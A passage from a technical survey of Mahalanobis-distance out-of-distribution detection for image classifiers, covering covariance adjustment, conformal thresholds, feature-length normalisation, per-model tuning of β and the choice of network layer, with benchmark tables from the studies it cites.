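| CIFAR-100, near | 80.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 83.0% | 81.2% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, near | 80.0% | 70.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
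| ImageNet, far | 92.6% | 86.3% | 90.9% | 90.7% |

Full matrices helped on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class for 512 features, but did badly on ImageNet, where the model overfitted despite its prior. On ImageNet, the coupled version gained one point on near OOD but lost almost two on far OOD. It also classified familiar images less accurately, at 76.5% against 80.4%. Linderman and colleagues recommend the hierarchical models when classes differ in shape and have few examples. The clearest evidence for this comes from two-dimensional simulations. On CIFAR-100, with only 500 images per class, RMD did better than all three.

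### Adjusting the matrix for each input

Guo and colleagues change the covariance matrix for every new input. They argue that outliers in the training data can inflate the variance in directions where OOD inputs also lie, which makes the distance less sensitive there. Their method divides each feature vector by its length and takes the part v that lies in the low-variance directions. It then measures the distance from each class mean with (Σ − vvᵀ)⁻¹ in place of Σ⁻¹. Write r for the deviation from a class mean and p for vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of such a matrix gives

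adjusted D² = rᵀΣ⁻¹r + (rᵀΣ⁻¹v)² / (1 − p)

If p is below 1, the last term is positive and the distance grows, which matches the motivation. But Guo and colleagues report that p is far above 1 on real features, and their method relies on this. The last term is then negative and, in whitened coordinates, removes slightly more than the squared component of r along v. The adjustment therefore seems to work by discarding much of an input's deviation in the quiet directions, which also fits their observation that it makes the scores less spread out.

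The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD sets. The middle column is their baseline, the Mahalanobis distance on features of length one.

| Network and ID data | Plain Mahalanobis | Features of length one | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.4% | 82.5% | 87.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 94.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |

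Most of the improvement on the first three networks comes from dividing each feature vector by its length. Part of the rest comes from using the within-class covariance matrix, which the middle-column baseline does not use. Guo and colleagues did not test that matrix with normalized features and no adjustment, so the contribution of the adjustment alone is uncertain. On ResNet-50, the AUROC was only 81.9% when the adjustment used the whole feature vector, so restricting it to the low-variance directions clearly helped there. On the ViT, the full method did no better than the plain score.

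For near-OOD detection on the CIFAR datasets, the adjustment raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8%, and that of RMD from 84.7% to 85.5%. The nearest-neighbour score reached 85.4%. Inverting a new matrix takes about 2 milliseconds per image, though the formula above would give the same result without inverting again.

### Choosing a threshold

If the features were Gaussian and the covariance matrix exact, a deployed detector's threshold could be set from the chi-squared distribution. At d = 2,000, 95% of familiar inputs would score below about 2,105. But when the matrix is estimated from 5,000 examples, new familiar inputs score 3,336 on average, so this threshold rejects nearly all of them. With 20,000 examples, it still rejects about 94%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training points is no better, because their distances stay close to 2,000 however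 many examples are used.

More data removes this bias but leaves two other problems. Real features are not Gaussian, and their lengths in particular can vary far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. The network has also fitted its training images, so their features tend to lie unusually close to the class means. Maciejewski and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 test images were farther from their class means than training images were, even by Euclidean distance, which doesn't use a covariance matrix.

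The remedy is to set the threshold on familiar inputs that neither the network nor the detector has used. A conformal p-value does this without any assumption about the shape of the scores. With m such calibration inputs, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1)

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the probability that p is at most 5% is itself at most 5%. With m = 999, the detector flags an input at the 5% level if its score is higher than the 50th highest calibration score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that p is essentially the false-alarm rate on the calibration set when the new score is used as the threshold.

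This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that it may not hold for the one set in use. For a continuous score, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With m = 999 and a target of 5%, the rate is between about 3.9% and 6.2% for 90% of calibration sets. With m = 99, the range is roughly 2% to 9%.

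A higher threshold can reduce the risk that a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance leads to a false-alarm rate above the target. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) looks for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. For a 5% target, 90% confidence and m = 999, this threshold, calculated from the beta distribution, is the 41st highest calibration score instead of the 50th. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for all thresholds at once, but this makes the detector somewhat less able to detect outliers. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) derives how large the calibration set must be for a similar guarantee when a detector combines several scores.

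None of these methods guarantees that OOD inputs will be detected. A detector that gave every input a random score would meet the 5% guarantee and flag only 5% of the lorries. The p-values also rank inputs in the same order as the scores, apart from ties, so they cannot improve a poor AUROC. The guarantee no longer holds if familiar inputs change after calibration, for example when a camera is replaced. It also covers familiar inputs as a whole, so with ten equally common species, an overall rate of 5% could mean 1% for nine of them and 41% for the tenth.

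Testing many inputs together needs more care because their p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the false alarm rate is about 20% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged, remains valid on average over calibration sets.

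## Feature length, normalisation and predicting where the score will work

ImageNet has enough training images to estimate the tied covariance matrix accurately, yet the Mahalanobis score works far better on some ImageNet models than on others. Müller and Hein compare two image transformers of similar accuracy, SwinV2-B (87.1%) and ViT-B augreg (84.5%). "Augreg" is a training recipe that alters the training images (augmentation) and discourages overfitting (regularisation). On NINCO, the plain score has an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B augreg, so the more accurate model accepts nearly twice as many unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors.

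### How long a Gaussian feature vector should be

The length ‖z‖ of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the features of a class are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Along the i-th eigenvector, z has the coordinate μ_i + √λ_i·g, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The square of this coordinate has mean μ_i² + λ_i and variance 2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i. Summing over the directions gives

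mean of ‖z‖² = tr Σ + ‖μ‖²

variance of ‖z‖² = sum of (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i)

where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues. For SwinV2-B's 1,024 features, let every eigenvalue be 1 and ‖μ‖² be 1,024. The squared length then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length is about 45, give or take 2%.

When Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, the vectors' lengths varied little within each class. The lengths of the real training features varied much more, both within and between classes, and their distribution had long tails.

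Such variation makes familiar and OOD inputs harder to separate by score. Suppose the deviation of each familiar image from its class mean is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a factor that varies between images with a standard deviation of 20%. At d = 1,024, the squared distance still averages 1,024, but its standard deviation grows from 45 to about 400. If OOD scores have the same standard deviation and average 200 higher, the AUROC falls from over 99% to about 64%.

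Müller and Hein checked the Gaussian assumption in two more ways. One was a quantile plot, which sorts the observed values and plots each one against the value a Gaussian variable would have at the same rank, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. They subtracted the class means from the training features and plotted the results along three directions. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, the ends of the curves bent away from the line because extreme values were much larger than a Gaussian would produce. The curves for ViT-B augreg stayed close to the line.

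The other check asks how well one covariance matrix fits all classes. For class k, let

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_k − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

After whitening, uᵀAu is the amount by which the variance of the class in direction u differs from the expected value of 1. The average of its square over all directions is

(2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2))

and the variance deviation is the average of this over all classes. A class with 50% more variance than expected in every direction has a value of 0.25. SwinV2-B scores 0.26, DeiT3-B 0.24 and ViT-B augreg 0.05. With about 1,200 images per class, sampling error in Gaussian features would account for only about 0.002.

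### Why short vectors look familiar

In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got low OOD scores and images with long ones got high scores, whether or not the images were familiar. To test the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a factor α and left the ImageNet test features unchanged. Doubling the lengths reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every NINCO image, as did setting α = 0, which turns every vector into the zero vector.

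Expanding the squared distance shows how this can happen:

D_k²(αz) = α² zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2α μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

At α = 0, only the last term remains, which is the squared length of the class mean after whitening. Familiar inputs lie in a thin shell at a squared distance of about d from their class mean. If a whitened class mean has a squared length less than d, the zero vector is closer to it than most members of the class are.

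Suppose d = 1,024 and every whitened class mean has a squared length of 500. An unfamiliar image has a whitened squared length of 1,500, about the same as a familiar image, but its vector is at right angles to every class mean, so the middle term is zero. Its score is 1,500 + 500 = 2,000, about twice that of a familiar image. If its vector were half as long, its squared length would be 375 and its score would be 375 + 500 = 875, lower than that of most familiar images.

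In the models that Müller and Hein examined, unfamiliar images from NINCO often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. Earlier reports had found that unfamiliar inputs have shorter vectors, but Müller and Hein say those findings came mostly from simple, heavily trained networks.

Synthetic images are a clearer case. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who built NINCO, also made 17 sets of artificial images, including black and single-colour pictures, that any detector should easily flag as unfamiliar. Pictures with so little variation often produce weak activations, and so short feature vectors. A detector fails on a set if its FPR95 is 10% or more. The plain Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2-B, and on 14 with a ViT-B that had CLIP training.

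### Mahalanobis++

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, removes length from the calculation.

1. Divide each training feature vector by its own length.
2. Compute the class means and the tied covariance matrix from these unit-length vectors.
3. Divide the feature vector of each new input by its own length, then compute the Mahalanobis score as usual.

Linear changes to the feature space, such as dividing every vector by the same constant, don't affect the score. Normalisation can change it because each vector is divided by its own length. The vectors z, 2z and z/2 all become the same point, so in the worked example the image with the halved vector gets the same score as the original.

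Normalisation also brought the features closer to the assumed model. The variance deviation of SwinV2-B fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and its quantile plots became straighter. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet's test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. With only 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% at random would affect about 920 classes, so the detector still rejected some classes far more than others.

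### The study of 44 models

Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models, using the five OOD sets of OpenOOD. The table gives the average FPR95 over all models.

| Score | Five OOD sets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| RMD, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |
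| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 than the plain score on 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2-B, the average fell from 41.6% to 26.7%, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as ViT-B augreg with the plain score. The neighbour score also uses unit-length vectors, so its higher FPR95 is not due to feature length. On these models, class means with a covariance matrix worked better than stored examples. RMD improved less than the plain score did, and after normalisation it had no advantage on NINCO.

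The largest gain was on a ResNet-50 trained contrastively with labels, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. This training compares only the directions of the vectors, so their lengths can vary freely. Without this model, the average gain would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

Müller and Hein tested eight networks on CIFAR-100 and found a similar improvement, from 52.5% to 44.1%. *MahaVar* reports a larger improvement on the same dataset, from 90.7% to 70.3%.

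Normalisation removed all failures on the synthetic images for SwinV2-B and the CLIP-trained ViT-B. Of the 39 models with published counts, 19 passed all 17 tests after normalisation, compared with four before. Nearly all of the 19 had been pre-trained on a larger collection than standard ImageNet. Among models trained on standard ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, went from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B went from 14 to 15. Feature length therefore only partly explains these failures.

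### The models that got worse

Two of the three exceptions were trained with augreg. Normalisation increased FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for ViT-B augreg and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the larger ViT-L augreg. Müller and Hein explain that the feature lengths of these models already vary about as little as the Gaussian model predicts and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis score, so normalisation has nothing to correct. That explains the lack of improvement but not the increase in FPR95, which suggests that feature length carried some useful information in these models.

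Such a loss is clearer in the third exception, a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels. Normalisation lowered its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near OOD but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far OOD.

Comparing augreg with a variant called augreg2 is close to a controlled experiment, because both start from the same pre-trained ViT-B but are fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentations. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its feature lengths vary widely and the plain score has an FPR95 of 54.2%. Fine-tuning alone can therefore determine whether the plain score works. Müller and Hein leave open why the original augreg recipe produces such even lengths.

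The next table compares the variance deviation with FPR95 for six models, all pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet. The three ViT-B models have the same architecture but were trained differently.

| Model | Variance deviation, plain | Unit length | FPR95, plain | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
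| ViT-B augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

A poor fit of the shared covariance matrix explains at most part of the problem, because a high deviation does not always go with a high FPR95. ConvNeXtV2-B has almost the same deviation as SwinV2-B, yet the plain score works as well on it as on ViT-B augreg. ViT-B miil gained the most from normalisation, 16.7 points, although its deviation fell by only 0.03. The scaling test shows that feature length affects the score, and normalisation usually helped across the 44 models, but the evidence that it helps by making the features more Gaussian is weaker.

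### Adjusting how much length counts

Janiak and colleagues treat full normalisation as one setting on a continuous scale. They replace each feature vector by

z / ‖z‖^β

and then fit the class means and covariance matrix to the new vectors. The direction stays the same and the length becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 this is the plain score, and with β = 1 it is Mahalanobis++.

Take two vectors with lengths 20 and 40. With β = 0.5, the lengths become 4.5 and 6.3, so the ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.4. With β = 1, both lengths are 1. With β = −1, they are 400 and 1,600, and the ratio grows to 4. With β = 2, they are 0.05 and 0.025, so the ratio is 2 again, but the vector that was longer is now shorter. Janiak and colleagues describe values above 1 as a stronger contraction, but the overall contraction doesn't affect the Mahalanobis score because only the relative lengths matter.

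They tried values of β from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best value varied widely between models and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Choosing β by its OOD results would require OOD examples, which a deployed detector lacks, so they looked for a way to choose it using the familiar data.

### A predictor based on familiar data

That guide combines two quantities. The first, m, is the average local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the features. The second is the slope of the within-class spectrum. Janiak and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of the tied covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

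log λ_i ≈ a + s·i

The size of the slope, |s|, measures how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next. If the eigenvalues of 768 features fall evenly on a log scale from 10 to 0.01, their natural logarithm drops by 6.9 over 767 steps, so |s| is 0.009. With m = 10, m|s| is 0.09.

Models with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.85, which is probably negative because they kept the slope's negative sign. This strong correlation makes the product a promising diagnostic, but there are several reasons to doubt that the relationship is causal.

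The comparison covered more than a dozen geometric measures on about twenty models. A measure chosen as the best of so many will look better on the models used to choose it than on new ones. Many of the models also belong to the same families or share pre-training data, so they are not independent tests.

The slope also depends on the number of features. The same range of eigenvalues gives a slope 2.7 times smaller over the 1,024 features of a ViT-L than over the 384 of a ViT-S. Larger models may therefore have lower products because they have more features, and they often detect OOD inputs better anyway.

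The proposed explanation does not quite fit the result either. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which classes must be very compact when the LID is low but can be less compact when it is high. They associate very compact classes with a steep spectrum, so a low LID with a shallow spectrum should be a bad combination. Instead, it gives the lowest product and therefore the best predicted performance.

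### How the rule chooses β

Changing β changes both m and s, so each model has a curve P(β) = m(β)|s(β)|. The selection rule works as follows.

1. For each β on the grid, transform a held-out part of the training features and compute P(β).
2. Average the values of P at the two ends of the grid.
3. Choose the β between the ends whose P is farthest from this average, in either direction.

Suppose P is 0.070 at one end of the curve and 0.074 at the other, and rises to 0.100 at β = 1. The average of the ends is 0.072, so the rule picks the peak at β = 1. If P instead starts and ends at 0.100 and dips to 0.080 at β = 0.25, the rule picks the trough. When the curve has no clear turning point, the rule picks the β with the highest P.

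Most of the curves have a peak, so the rule usually picks a β where the product is high, even though models with a low product performed better in the comparison across models. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between models need not hold within one model. But if lowering the product improved detection, the best β would lie where the product is lowest, so the rule's choice of a high product considerably weakens the causal reading.

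Once the rule is chosen, applying it requires no OOD data. But nothing in the familiar data explains why a peak should be right for one model and a trough for another, so the evidence for treating peaks and troughs alike comes from results on OOD sets.

### Size and stretch

To explain why LID and slope might matter, Janiak and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into two factors. Let r be an input's deviation from the nearest class mean, and p_i the share of its squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. Then

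D² = ‖r‖² · (p₁/λ₁ + … + p_d/λ_d)

The first factor, the size, is the squared Euclidean distance from the mean. The second, the stretch, is large when the deviation lies mostly in low-variance directions. For the horse cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the point at (3, 1) from the mean has a size of 10, of which 80% lies along the ellipse's long axis and 20% along its short axis. Its stretch is therefore 0.8/9 + 0.2/1 = 0.289. Multiplying size by stretch gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.89, the same as before.

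Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of log D² over familiar images is

Var(log size) + Var(log stretch) + 2 Cov(log size, log stretch)

Janiak and colleagues call this total the instability of the score. The covariance was mostly negative, so images far from their class mean in Euclidean distance tended to have a lower stretch, which partly evened out their scores. As β rose, the instability increased for a ViT but decreased for BEiTv2 and a CLIP-trained ViT. This is one possible reason why the best value of β differs between models.

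The factorisation is exact, so the experiments that support it mostly confirm the algebra. Rotating every deviation at random, for example, changes its stretch but not its size. The link to LID and slope is much weaker. Janiak and colleagues predicted the instability from the logarithm of the LID, the slope and a measure of the spectrum's curvature. Even with three coefficients fitted separately for each model, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual instability was only about 0.54. Instability also describes only familiar images, so a low value doesn't guarantee that OOD images score higher.

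### How much the choice of β adds

The main comparison covers 12 models, and a fuller one covers 21. The figures are average FPR95 over the same five OOD sets.

| Score | Models | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| RMD | 12 | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| RMD | 21 | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

The gain over β = 1 for the Mahalanobis score is only 0.7 points on 12 models and 0.4 points on 21 models. Janiak and colleagues report a larger gain on near OOD, where FPR95 falls from 59.0% to 57.8%, than on far OOD, where it falls from 20.6% to 20.2%.

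Most of the gain comes from three models. Across the 21 models, the chosen β did better than β = 1 on 13, worse on six and the same on two. ViT-B augreg and ViT-L augreg improved by 2.9 points each, and a version of EVA02 trained without class labels improved by 4.0. The other 18 models became slightly worse on average. For the two augreg models, the rule essentially matched the plain score (β = 0), with FPR95 of 35.8% and 25.3% against 35.7% and 25.3%. The rule therefore helps mainly by avoiding normalisation on models that do not need it.

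The two studies' results differ by more than these gains. For the same ViT-B augreg checkpoint and the same plain score, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 of 25.7%, and Janiak and colleagues report 35.7%. They also list different accuracies for the checkpoint, 84.5% and 78.5%, so the two groups may have prepared the images differently. A practitioner could gain more by checking details such as image preparation than by tuning β.

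Janiak and colleagues list other limits of the selection rule. They tested it only on image models with ImageNet as the familiar data, it uses one β for all OOD inputs, and it does not always find the best β.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use the geometry of familiar data to choose between detectors instead of adjusting one. They use eight measurements of neural collapse in a network's training features to predict which detectors will be among the best for that network. They fitted the predictor to results from VGG-13, a convolutional network, and applied it to ResNet-18 without refitting it.

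The predicted shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. This shortfall is calculated for the best detector on each shortlist, and the measurements do not show which one that is. The method needs no OOD data for the new network but needs OOD results from earlier networks.

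## The choice of layer

A detector can compute the Mahalanobis distance using features from the penultimate layer, an earlier layer, or several layers together. An input can be close to the training data at one layer and very far from it at another, depending on what makes the input unusual.

### What each layer keeps

In a convolutional network, a unit in the first few layers receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it can respond only to local patterns such as edges, colours and fine texture. Each later layer combines the outputs of the layer before it over a wider area, and the last layers mostly keep information that helps distinguish the training classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) accordingly uses the second of ResNet-18's four stages for information about texture and the fourth for information about content. The division is not sharp, since Kamoi and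 Kobayashi detected house numbers at the penultimate layer through information that the classifier hardly used.

Suppose an early layer has two whitened features, one for the grain of the picture and one for the shape of the legs, and the next layer keeps only the second. A new camera that shifts the grain by 5 standard deviations adds 25 to a horse's squared distance at the first layer and nothing at the second. A donkey, by contrast, has fur, legs and a field behind it that all give ordinary values in the early layers. Only a later layer, which combines these over the whole animal, can show that together they do not match a horse or a sheep.

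A later layer cannot add information about the image, because the network computes it from earlier layers. It can still make an unfamiliar image easier to detect by removing variation in background and lighting that would otherwise hide its differences from familiar images.

### Averaging over image positions

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each feature, with one number per image position. A layer with 64 features on a 32-by-32 grid outputs 65,536 numbers per image, and their covariance matrix would have over four billion entries. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced each grid with its average, which leaves 64 numbers. The later image studies in this section do the same.

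Average pooling discards where the responses occur and how concentrated they are. A response of 10.24 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.01, as a response of 0.01 at all 1,024 positions. A small foreign object can therefore cause a strong local response and still hardly move the feature vector. Averaging preserves the effect of a change to the whole image, such as noise from a new sensor, much better.

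### Learned layer weights

Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at the end of every block of a network, with separate class means and a separate tied covariance matrix for each. On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the early blocks often did better than the final features. This was the case for TinyImageNet, for the LSUN collection of scenes, and for adversarial images, which are familiar pictures altered to mislead the classifier. They therefore combined the layers in a weighted sum:

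α₁M₁ + … + α_L M_L

Here M_l is the score at layer l. The weights α_l came from a logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD validation images, so layers that did not help got weights near zero. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the weighted sum lowered FPR95 on house numbers from 45.49% to 8.55%, without input pre-processing.

These validation images came from the same collection as the OOD test images. When Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarial images instead, house numbers became harder to detect. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the table shows the share of OOD images that their full method detected while accepting 95% of ID images (100% minus FPR95). The tuning also set the size of the pre-processing step, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

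| Network | OOD data | Tuned on the OOD collection | Tuned on adversarial images | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 20.4% |
| ResNet | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 18.8% |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% | 26.7% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet | 86.6% | 87.2% | 17.6% |
| DenseNet | LSUN | 91.4% | 91.4% | 16.7% |

The method beat softmax confidence under either kind of tuning. Tuning without OOD examples lowered its score by 21 to 50 points on the ResNet, but did not lower it on the DenseNet for two of the three collections. A user without OOD data could not tell which case applied.

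Tuning on the target collection overstates what a deployed detector can do, because the regression weights the layers by how well they separate that one source from familiar pictures. The test then measures how well the detector recognizes a source used to tune it.

Suppose two layers give independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. House numbers raise only the first score, by 3, and donkeys raise only the second, also by 3. A regression tuned on house numbers puts all the weight on the first layer, which gives an AUROC of 98% on house numbers and 50% on donkeys. Equal weights give 93% on both. *TrustMix* (2026) uses the safer method of averaging the distances from all blocks, and reports a better OOD signal in deeper networks than from the last layer alone.

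### Artefacts in chest X-rays

*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) tests whether any single layer, or any fixed weighting of layers, suits every kind of OOD input. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet-18 to tell chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart from those showing a collapsed lung. They made OOD images by adding an artefact at a random position to held-out scans, and computed the Mahalanobis score after every module (a single operation such as a convolution or a ReLU) in the network.

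Grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image were easier to detect in the earlier layers, and detection was poor in the last hidden layer. For a white ring, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. Layer weights optimized for one artefact made the other harder to detect.

Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested real differences between scans. They labelled half of the frontal scans in the collection by hand to find those with pacemakers. They trained one network to recognize fluid around the lungs using scans without any medical devices, and used scans showing pacemakers as the OOD inputs. They trained another on the same task using only men's scans, with women's scans as the OOD inputs. The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18, averaged over five splits of the data.

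| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single module | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score was slightly worse than softmax confidence, and leaving that layer out of the sum improved the result by 6 to 7 points. The last row is an upper bound, because finding the best module required the OOD scans. The best module was number 51 for pacemakers and number 44 for women's scans. Both are deep in the network, and in a second network, VGG16, both best modules were in the deepest part. The real scans therefore support the claim that different OOD inputs need different depths less strongly than the artificial artefacts do, but they are strong evidence against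 relying on the last hidden layer.

The AUROC generally rose after a ReLU, compared with the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. Average pooling is a likely explanation. At test time, batch normalisation rescales and shifts each feature by fixed amounts, which doesn't change the Mahalanobis score. A convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, so the averages of its outputs are weighted sums of the averages of its inputs, apart from effects at the image borders. Local patterns affect the averages only after the ReLU. For example, responses of 3 and −3 at two positions average 0 before the ReLU and 1.5 after it.

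No single weighting detected both artefacts well, so Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed using several detectors at different depths. They divided the network into four branches at the points where it reduces the image resolution, with one detector per branch. Each detector standardizes the scores of all modules in its branch, using their means and standard deviations on the training data, and adds them up. The system flags a scan if any of the four detectors does.

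Using a separate detector for each branch helps when an input stands out at only one depth. Suppose the four branches give independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the system is allowed to flag 5% of familiar scans. Each separate detector can then flag only about 1.25% of them. If an artefact raises one branch's score by 3, the separate detectors flag it 78% of the time, compared with 44% for a threshold on the sum. If it raises all four scores by 1.5, the threshold on the sum flags it 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the separate detectors.

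For the network trained on men's scans, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% on the two OOD groups together, compared with 68.1% for a single sum with optimized weights. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of familiar scans accepted and the share of OOD scans flagged. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the four thresholds using the same OOD tasks, so 71.4% is also an upper bound. They leave open how to set the thresholds without OOD data.

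### One model for all layers

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger presents PRISM, a detector that joins the layers' features before it measures any distance.

1. Average the features of several layers over image positions, or over tokens in a transformer, and divide each layer's vector by its length.
2. Join these vectors into one long vector.
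3. Find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of the training images vary most.
4. Within those directions, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with a tied covariance matrix.
5. Multiply it by the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside those directions.

Joining the layers lets the covariance matrix account for correlations between them, which a sum of separate scores ignores. Keeping only 512 directions limits the error in the covariance estimate, which would be larger for the full vector. All estimates come from ID data, and the settings are the same for every data set. The table gives average AUROCs for PRISM and three alternatives, where "learned weights" is the weighted sum of Lee and colleagues.

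| Score | Uses OOD data for tuning | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | No | 89.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 89.9% | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Learned weights | Yes | 54.4% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | No | 90.0% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

The plain score's 89.8% is far above the 55% and 74% that Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues used a later version of the ResNet-50 weights, and their average also includes pictures of digits and clothing.

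The earlier layers added almost nothing on ImageNet but nearly 11 points over Mahalanobis++ on medical images. Many of the medical test sets differ from the training data in instrument, staining or type of scan, which fits the idea that early layers respond to such changes. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, PRISM scored only 68.8%, against 75.5% for RMD on the penultimate layer. That comparison is less reliable because SSB-hard contains ImageNet objects.

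Multiplying the two parts is simple but not always best. An input with twice the usual distance inside the 512 directions and half the usual squared length outside them gets an ordinary score. On the medical images, the part outside the directions did better alone (95.7%) than the product did, but on ImageNet it reached only 76.4%.

The learned weights scored highest on medical images but were close to chance on ImageNet. To see why, Krumpl and colleagues fitted weights for a ResNet's four blocks on one OOD set at a time. The weights were largest for early blocks on some changes in microscope images of tissue, for middle blocks on some surgical videos, and for late blocks on ImageNet. Even the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO, produced different weights.

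Ray also joins layers, using the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A small trained layer reduces their 640 features to 512, and Ray divides the result by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. A second small network then combines the distance with two other measures of uncertainty. Ray trained that network on 5,000 images of house numbers and 2,000 of random noise as examples of OOD inputs. The test used other house numbers, new noise images and 50 classes from CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 was the only source new to the detector. The best version averaged an AUROC of 94.8%. It omitted centre loss, a training term that pulls each class's features together.

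The evidence for adding the earlier stage is modest. With centre loss, the average was 93.7% with both stages and 92.7% with the last one alone, and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.85 points. The gain came from house numbers (91.6% against 89.9%) and noise, while CIFAR-100 showed no gain (89.6% against 89.7%). One would expect this pattern if early layers mainly respond to texture, but each figure comes from a single run. House numbers were detected better (92.2%) when only noise served as OOD examples, which contradicts Ray's argument that training on real house numbers improves their detection.

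### Representing a text

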